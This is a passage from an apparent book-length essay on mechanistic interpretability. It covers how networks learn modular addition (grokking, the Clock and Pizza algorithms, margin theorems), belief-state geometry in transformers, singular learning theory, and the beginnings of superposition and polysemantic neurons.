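With any single frequency, some wrong answer scores within 0.38 of the right one. The closest wrong answer differs for each frequency, so when the frequencies are summed, every wrong answer scores 3.5 below the right one. The gap for a single frequency is much smaller when p is large, and for p = 113 it is only 0.0015.

### Grokking

A network could also memorise the answers. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tasks like this one first get every training example right and start to answer new examples correctly only much later, often abruptly. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

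In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it acts like a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data.

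To see what happened in between, they measured how well each checkpoint performed without the frequencies that the finished network relies on, and how well it performed with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using these frequencies. The rotation mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. The loss on new pairs dropped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interfered with the general one until weight decay removed it.

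Without weight decay or another restraint on complexity, these networks never generalised. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the decay in a two-layer network after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. With no decay, the network memorised every training label, including the false ones, and got 0% of new pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it got nearly everything right but still memorised the false labels. At 0.0005 it generalised without fitting the false labels, and at 0.001 training did not converge.

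Memorising and rotating can both bring the training loss close to zero, so the training loss alone does not determine which is better. Rotating is better when the objective also includes a penalty term.

### The mechanism inside the transformer

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It uses five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine them:

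cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate c, the output weights hold the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc), and produce

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network adds these scores over the five frequencies, as in the bottom row of the table.

The evidence for this description is unusually complete. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of that neuron's variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss sharply. Removing everything that the five frequencies use from the neurons' output raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

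In one test, they replaced the network's scores with the clean five-cosine formula, and the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This means the network contained leftovers that made it slightly worse, so it was not at its true-loss optimum. As with the dung flies, the shortfall was too small to matter much, but someone who assumed that every component helped would have looked for a purpose that the leftovers don't have.

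### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks find the same algorithm as Nanda's, which they called the Clock. They found a second algorithm, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention they had fixed to weight every token equally.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, ten is at 300° and three is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do.

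The Pizza algorithm first averages the two points. The midpoint of ten and three lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Twelve and one also add up to one, and their midpoint lies in the same direction, nearly at the rim. The midpoint of four and nine lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line, with a pair of opposite "slices" around it. To read off the answer, the network doubles the angle, since 15° and 195° both double to 30°. It approximates the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, can easily compute absolute values.

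The two algorithms leave different traces in the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, so it is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock face. One and seven have their midpoint at the centre, and so do two and eight, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, eight and ten. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, with p = 59, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. For each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

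The same network had three other circles that compensated for the weak spots of the main ones but contributed little to its final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles are left over from early in training, when the network needed them, and that weight decay later reduced their influence.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention continuously from fixed to normal. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention approached normal, and wider networks switched later. Sansom proposed this kind of comparison for biological constraints. All the networks compared reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so accuracy cannot explain why one has the Clock and another the Pizza. Many networks had neither, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged their embeddings in clean circles. Others formed lines or more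 complicated curves, which the researchers left unexplained. Their threshold for a circle was strict, however, so some of the rest may have been slightly impure circles.

### The widest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that rotation is the best algorithm for one kind of network, where "best" means giving the network the largest margin. For each pair of inputs, the gap is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The network's margin is the smallest gap over all pairs, measured at a fixed overall size of the weights.

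The margin matters because the loss alone can't distinguish between mechanisms that answer every training pair correctly. For any such mechanism in a network of this kind, multiplying all the weights by a larger and larger number pushes the loss towards zero, though it never gets there. A small penalty on the weights favours the mechanism with the widest margin for a given size of weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best penalised network approaches the widest possible.

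Gradient descent also has a bias of this kind without any penalty. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li showed in 2019 that, for a broad class of networks that already fit their data, training moves towards weights that meet the basic conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions can hold at a point that isn't the global maximum. In Wang and colleagues' run without weight decay, the network still failed on every new pair, so this bias evidently doesn't reliably select the general solution.

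The theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns networks with one hidden layer, in which neuron i adds the following to the score of candidate c:

(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² × wᵢ(c)

Here u, v and w are the neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. The network must have at least 4(p − 1) neurons, p must be a prime greater than 2, and the data must include all p² pairs. The size of the weights is an unusual measure called the L₂,₃ norm: take the length of each neuron's list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root. Under these conditions the widest possible margin is

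√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

In every network that attains it, each active neuron's weights are cosine waves of a single frequency, and the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies also appears in at least one neuron.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because its average contribution to the gap is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three strengths, one for each set of weights. Suppose a neuron that uses one frequency contributes 1. If it splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each frequency contributes (1/2)^(3/2) = 0.35, for a total of 0.71. Giving different frequencies to different neurons causes no such loss, because a neuron's term in the norm and its output both grow as the cube of its weights. Spreading the neurons over all the frequencies widens the margin by evening out the scores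 of the wrong answers, as in the table for p = 7.

This is a real optimality prediction because other solutions exist. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that answers every pair correctly without this concentration of frequencies, but with a smaller margin. When they trained networks that met the theorem's conditions, the margin approached the predicted maximum and the neurons had almost exactly one frequency each.

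The unusual norm is a reason for caution, because the researchers could have chosen it to make the known answer optimal. Engineers normally penalise the sum of squared weights, and the cubed version suits the proof because it matches how the output of these particular neurons grows. But the prediction also held approximately in a network the researchers trained with ReLU neurons and the ordinary penalty, where a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

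### All the frequencies or a handful

The theoretical optimum for p = 113 uses all 56 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. To estimate how much this reduces the gap, we can give the frequencies equal strength and divide the gap by their number, which keeps the total weight fixed in the theorem's sense. The gap is then 1.01 with all 56 frequencies, 0.48 with the transformer's five, where the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and 0.0015 with one. Five frequencies therefore achieve almost half of the best gap. The theorem covers a different network, so this calculation doesn't show how far the transformer falls short of its own optimum.

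McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies when each input number has its own input line. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, networks learn only a handful, and that number grows with the logarithm of p. The researchers also prove that a handful is enough for a reasonable gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. By their formula, six frequencies picked at random for p = 113 have at least a 90% chance of keeping every wrong answer's score below the right answer's by a tenth of the top score. A p ten times as large would need only eight.

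They say they don't know why the number drops. A trainable embedding might have to carry every frequency in use, so that each extra one adds more weight than it is worth. The handful would then be optimal under a different penalty, but this explanation needs independent evidence. For now, the number of frequencies depends on the architecture, and the maximum-margin theorem predicts it correctly only for networks like those it describes.

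### How the starting weights choose a frequency

Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how one frequency comes to dominate in each neuron. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on all input pairs for p = 23, and analysed a simplified version with squared activations and small starting weights.

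In this version, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently at first. Each frequency has a strength and a phase (the position of the wave's peak) in both the input and output weights. In the final network, the output phase is always twice the input phase, and misalignment is any departure from this. A frequency grows fastest when its misalignment is zero, and training gradually reduces the misalignment. The frequency that starts out strong and well aligned comes to dominate the neuron, and He and colleagues compare the starting values to lottery tickets.

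A small initial lead is enough because growth feeds on itself. If the phases are aligned and all the strengths equal x, the equations of Wang and colleagues reduce, in suitable units, to

rate of change of x = x² − λx

where λ is the weight decay. Without decay, a frequency that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t. Suppose one starts at 0.010 and another at 0.012. By time 80 they have reached 0.05 and 0.30, so a lead of 20% has become a factor of six. With λ = 0.011, the weaker one would shrink to nothing while the stronger one still grew. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe weight decay as a threshold, and in their experiments most neurons faded away while the few that grew had one dominant frequency.

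Each resulting neuron is unreliable alone, because it gives the right answer a high score but adds errors that depend on its frequency and phase. In the network of He and colleagues, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, with phases spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up their scores, most of the errors cancel, much as mistakes do in a majority vote. He and colleagues derive the total for the idealised case of perfectly even phases and squared activations. For p = 23 and the question 3 + 5, the right answer 8 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1, up to a common factor.

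The two false peaks are at twice each input, 3 + 3 and 5 + 5. They come from squaring, which produces a term combining each input with itself as well as the useful term combining the two. In the optimal network that Morwani et al. construct, all the wrong answers tie. That network has separate weights for the first and second input, so its neurons can vary the difference between the two input phases and cancel the unwanted terms. The network in He et al. applies the same weights to both inputs, so it cannot cancel them. Its architecture limits how good its best mechanism can be, even though both networks learn waves of a single frequency.

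He and colleagues also found that the frequencies in their network were already growing during memorisation, and that the memorised solution was a distorted version of the final one. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies from each neuron. This suggests that memorising and generalising solutions can share parts instead of simply competing, which complicates the usual account of grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), for example, treats memorising and generalising circuits as the only two families that matter for the loss in this task.

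### One algorithm under the variety

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network finds the number that is in all the sets. This works even when p is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues found that simple waves describe first-layer neurons very well in networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's architectures.

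Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They took one Clock network and one Pizza network from the models that Zhong and colleagues had released, and grouped the neurons in each by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. The Pizza's averaging would produce this shape. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

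Some differences remain. Zhong and colleagues measured how the output scores respond to the inputs and found that the two networks were far apart. The shared disc appears earlier, at the inputs to the neurons, so the networks can be alike there and still differ at the output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a network which receives its two inputs side by side, without adding them first, forms a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. They regard the disc as a flattened version of the doughnut and count both as one family. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the networks have in common, but a researcher predicting the effect of a particular ablation still needs to know which version is present.

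### How far optimality explains the result

Wave-based solutions recur widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them even in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Optimality predicts these solutions, but Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation, which derives the waves from the training data and the first steps of gradient descent without mentioning the margin. Raising a by one shifts every right answer by one, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts, so the gradient acts on each frequency almost separately. They applied the same method to another operation, XOR, and observed the frequencies it predicted. By Orzack and Sober's reasoning, the good fit does not favour either explanation, since the waves may be optimal and yet appear because gradient descent amplifies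 them first.

A different optimality argument would have led researchers to look for the wrong structure. Theorists of classification have described an ideal arrangement called neural collapse, in which a network places its p classes at equal distances, as far apart as possible. This takes p − 1 dimensions, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition form two-dimensional circles. These networks compute the answers using the relations between them, such as 8 coming after 7, which the ideal arrangement does not represent.

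Even the right optimality model predicts only the family of algorithms. A researcher who knew the theorem could have looked for waves in Nanda's transformer and found them, but would have expected 56 frequencies instead of five. Both the number of frequencies a network keeps and whether it averages its inputs before combining them depend on the architecture. In the networks whose early training He and colleagues analysed, each neuron's final frequency depends on its random starting weights, so another seed would give the same neuron a different frequency.

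## Belief states predicted from optimal inference

The margin theorem describes the best weights for one kind of network. A more general result, which applies to networks that predict sequences, specifies the information any ideal predictor must keep, however it is built. Researchers have used this result to predict the shape that activations form inside transformers, and the predictions have matched the observed shapes unusually closely.

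### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a state that the observer cannot see. One example, Mess3, has three states and three letters. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays in the same state with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the letter that matches its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability α, or each of the other two letters with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time, and the letter matches the state 60% of the time.

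An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. The probabilities start at one third each. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the chances that each state would emit an A, and rescales them to add up to 1. The belief is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

The process may move to another state before the next letter. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48, and the other two become 0.26 each. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies these probabilities by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to get 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Their sum, 0.304, is the probability that an ideal predictor would have given to B. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

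In general, if η is the old belief and the letter z arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(z) / (sum of the entries of ηT(z))

where T(z) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and emitting z.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw any belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The update for A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer to corner 1, and the updates for B and C do the same for the other two corners. The next letter can again be A, B or C, so the three copies become nine smaller ones, then 27 after another letter, and so on. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach therefore form a fractal.

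### The fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. Training used only the letters, not the hidden states that generated them. They calculated the ideal belief for every possible input of up to ten letters and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream. The regression found a plane in the activation space where the points formed the predicted fractal.

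A regression on 64 numbers might produce many shapes, so the researchers checked whether it would produce this one regardless of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20% of the cases, it still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. The match was poor early in the network's training and improved as the loss fell.

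In Mess3, the belief and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear readout cannot show whether a network tracks the hidden state or only the next-letter probabilities. A second source distinguishes these cases. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Some beliefs about this source give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later ones. An ideal predictor has to keep these beliefs distinct, even if it is scored only on the next bit, because the difference affects its later predictions.

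The network did keep the beliefs apart. Distances between its representations matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation explained, so 1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities. But this geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. Looking in more places gives a theory more chances to succeed, but there is a good reason to look beyond the last layer here, since that layer needs only the next-bit probabilities and can drop the rest.

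Optimality also does not require the readout to be linear. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the bit-comparing task perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. The theory of ideal prediction therefore explains which information the trained network holds, but the linear arrangement must come from something else, such as the architecture or gradient descent.

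### What attention can compute

The hand calculation was recursive, because each new belief depended on the one before. An attention layer works differently. At each position it takes a contribution from every earlier token, weights the contributions and adds them up, all in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what belief updating would look like under this restriction. They proposed that the layer adds a separate correction for each letter:

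belief after d letters = π + Σₛ [P(state now | letter s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any letter is seen, one third for each state, and the sum runs over the d letters seen so far. Each bracket is the change that letter s would make to the belief about the current state if it were the only letter seen.

The equation predicts how fast old letters lose influence. When the process moves, a state with probability p ends up with probability (1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p), which equals x + (1 − 3x)p. A probability of one third stays the same, and any departure from one third is multiplied by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 for x = 0.15. In the hand calculation, the probability of state 1 fell from 0.60 to 0.48, so its excess over one third fell by this factor, from 0.267 to 0.147. The factor applies at every step, so a letter two steps back should count for 30% as much as the current one, and a letter four steps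 back for 9%.

We can compare the two kinds of updating for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6:

| Letters seen | Ideal belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| A, A | 73.5%, 13.3%, 13.3% | 74.7%, 12.7%, 12.7% |
| A, B | 31.6%, 51.3%, 17.1% | 34.7%, 52.7%, 12.7% |
| A many times | 81.8%, 9.1%, 9.1% | 92.6%, 3.7%, 3.7% |

The sum becomes too extreme after a run of identical letters, because it counts each letter as if the observer had learned nothing from the others. If the letters matched their states 80% of the time, a long run of As would push the sum for state 1 to 137%, which is impossible for a probability.

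Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and examined the activations after attention and after the MLP. The attention weights hardly depended on which letters the input contained, and they fell with distance at close to the predicted rate. The vectors the head copied from A, B and C pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the sum of corrections predicts, which looks quite different from the ideal one. The MLP then changed it into something close to the ideal. A researcher who looked for the ideal geometry straight after attention would not have found it, and might have concluded that the network did not track beliefs.

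The theory also makes a riskier prediction. When x is greater than one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter's influence has to alternate in sign with its distance. With x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1 now, and an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Because attention weights can never be negative, one head should be unable to produce this pattern, though two heads that push in opposite directions could. Single-head transformers did predict worse in these cases and formed an incomplete geometry. With a second head they reached the predicted solution, and the two heads did push in opposite directions.

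Parker and Simmons did something similar when they added the female's anatomy to their model of the dung fly. Orzack and Sober wanted such constraints to have independent support. Here the support is as good as it could be, since anyone can read in the code that attention adds contributions using weights that are never negative. The assumption that male flies cannot recognise virgins may have no such support.

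The account would have been refuted if the attention weights had depended heavily on the letters, if the rate of decay had not followed x, or if a single head had coped with x = 0.5. The decay itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because Piotrowski and colleagues noticed it in the trained network before they derived the formula for it. The relations they derived afterwards, such as how long the copied vectors should be, also mostly held. However, the vectors for the first two input positions had the opposite sign to the one predicted, and the match gradually gets worse for sources with α outside the range 0.2 to 0.6.

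They also did not prove that the sum of corrections is the best an attention layer could do. The sum is a natural way to fit ideal updating into attention, but the overconfidence in the table suggests that other weights might give a better sum. So the result does not establish that the network reached the optimum for its architecture.

### Simple representations that cost accuracy

Sometimes a network keeps less than the ideal predictor would, even though its architecture has room for more. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five independent hidden processes. Each token encoded the output of all five, and nothing in the data marked which part came from which process. A network could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes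 ten. When the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses nothing. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained networks' activations, even when their residual streams had 480.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become entangled, and tracking them separately loses useful information. The networks still settled on roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. When the noise was strong, the networks later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy, but when it was weak, they stayed at about ten dimensions throughout training. The training code contained no weight decay, so the preference for the simpler representation did not come from an added penalty.

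### Optimality with a price on complexity

Researchers can accommodate such preferences by saying that networks minimise the sum of loss and a complexity penalty. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the geometry of the network determines this penalty, so researchers can't set it afterwards to suit the result.

The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner does not settle on one set of weights but gives every possible setting a probability, which it updates as examples arrive. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how the probability spreads over different solutions. For the settings close to one solution, the free energy is minus the logarithm of their total share, before rescaling, so the solution with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. After n examples it is approximately

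F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss of the solution and λ is its learning coefficient. To find λ, take all the nearby settings whose loss is within some small amount ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. A small λ therefore means that many neighbouring settings do almost as well.

The learning coefficient, λ, depends on how much of the weight space around a solution also has low loss, so it can differ between models with the same number of weights. For two weights, a and b, λ is 1 if the excess loss is a² + b², because both must be near zero for the loss to be low. If the excess loss is a²b², only one of them has to be near zero, and λ is ½. Margin maximisation instead compares solutions by the size of the weights they need.

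Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a learning coefficient of 10, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.48 and a coefficient of 40:

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, accurate | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 756 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,168 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 48,461 | Accurate |

The gain in accuracy grows in proportion to n, but the complexity penalty grows only with log n, so the accurate solution becomes more probable than the simple one at just over 14,000 examples. The switch is sharp. At 10,000 examples the free energies still differ by 76, which means odds of more than 10³² to 1 in favour of the simple solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) applies this reasoning to regions within a single network and describes learning as a series of jumps between them.

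Real networks learn by gradient descent, and Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for evidence in in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For each input, the researchers drew a linear relation from a fixed list and gave the network up to 16 noisy examples of it. A network can memorise the list and work out which relation applies, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that also works for relations that aren't on the list. Memorising always gives a lower training loss, but as the list gets longer, the advantage shrinks and there is more to store.

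The outcome depended on list length, as the trade-off predicts. Transformers trained on 128 relations or fewer ended up as memorisers, some after first approaching ridge regression, while those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with list length, and passed that of ridge regression at about the lengths where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising. However, the estimate stopped rising beyond 32 relations, which the researchers did not expect. The formula also implies that memorising must eventually be favoured for any finite list, but the networks with long lists stayed close to ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues mention limited capacity and too little training as possible reasons.

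### Predicting when transformers memorise

Rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, explains behaviour as the best adaptation to the data under stated limits on computation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to whether transformers memorise or generalise, and makes numerical predictions of their behaviour.

In the simplest of their three tasks, the network is given a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the draws so far are three red balls and one blue. A memorising predictor assigns probability only to those two urns. The draws favour the mostly red urn by 81 to 1, so it gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red. A generalising predictor starts with every mixture of colours equally likely, which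 gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. Both are ideal Bayesian predictors, but under different assumptions about how urns are generated. The memoriser has lower loss in training, but the generaliser does better on new urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. After N training steps, the weights follow from

ln(odds for memorising) = γN^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔK

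ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising, which they estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and comparing the file sizes. They fitted three numbers to the networks' behaviour. Two of them, γ and a, set how quickly evidence accumulates, and the third, an exponent inside ΔK, sets how heavily complexity counts. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, which favours the generaliser. As N grows, the loss term catches up, but this takes longer when there are more urns to memorise.

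The model used three fitted numbers for each set of 11 training runs and closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. The average R² for the regression task was 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two measurements drifted away from the curve. Networks with wider MLP layers memorised more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was lower.

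That penalty is less well supported than the constraint on attention, because Wurgaft and colleagues inferred it from the behaviour it helps to explain. They also did not examine the weights, and, as with Wentworth's coherence theorems, a network can behave as if it averaged two predictors without containing either. Two predictors are not always enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four to describe networks trained on Markov chains, since a network may memorise or generalise, and in either case may use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs.

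*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) offers a rival explanation of the same choice, without a penalty on complexity. It assumes that separate sub-circuits memorise and generalise, and that each learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss. The outcome then depends on which learns faster. This theory explains the choice by the course of training, while Wurgaft and colleagues explain it by a goal, and both may fit the same curves. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by speeding up learning in one sub-circuit without changing the complexity of what either has to learn.

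### Belief states in language models

All these experiments used small networks and data from a source that the researchers had defined. For ordinary text, nobody can list the hidden states or calculate the ideal beliefs, and a full set of those beliefs would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. A linear readout shows that the information is present, but as Levine points out, researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that the network uses it. The 2024 experiments did not include such interventions.

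Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 were probably not in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear readout recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

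The researchers then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief. The models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, and inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. So the models use at least part of what the readout finds. It is less clear which part they use, because changing a belief usually changes the odds for the next letter too, and the models might respond only to those odds.

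There are other reasons to doubt a simple account based on optimality. The 9-billion-parameter model typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better. The readout also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, so a high R² is partly due to the readout itself. Balcells and colleagues also selected sources that language models can learn to predict well.

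Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea knew the ring and the writing model's probabilities, so could calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active. A network with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, represented that belief only roughly, and the best readout had an R² of 0.49.

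Most of that score doesn't depend on knowing the ring. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference to what the first network had learned about how the hidden state moves. The two networks scored the same on the part of each document before the direction first changed, where knowing the ring wouldn't help even an ideal observer.

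## Neurons that respond to unrelated features

In the belief-state experiments, researchers read information from a whole layer at once. A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one thing, and some neurons nearly do. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detects French text in a language model with 70 million parameters, and removing it raised the loss by 8%. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' legs and cars.

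Labeling a polysemantic neuron after only one of its features is misleading. If a neuron responds to both cars and cats, a researcher who has only seen it respond to cars may take its activity as a sign of a car when the picture shows a cat. Disabling the neuron to learn how the network handles cars will also damage the way it handles cats.

It is hard to measure how common these neurons are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each of two classes of film review. The two sets shared more than 60% of their neurons, whereas two random sets would share about 30%. But film reviews have a lot in common, so the overlap doesn't show that the neurons respond to unrelated features. Neurons that respond to a single word with two meanings, such as "bank", can also confound the usual measures (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, 2026).

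Human judgement is also an unreliable guide. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions in the same layer and 14% for random sets of sentences.

### Sharing as the best use of limited space

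The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that it is useful for features to share neurons. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, but this interference rarely matters if the features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement superposition.

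Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a network has to store two on–off features in a single number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could store only the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the first minus the second, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and the network reports both as absent. The expected squared error of this second method is 2p².

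| Probability of each feature | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues extends this to many features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild them:

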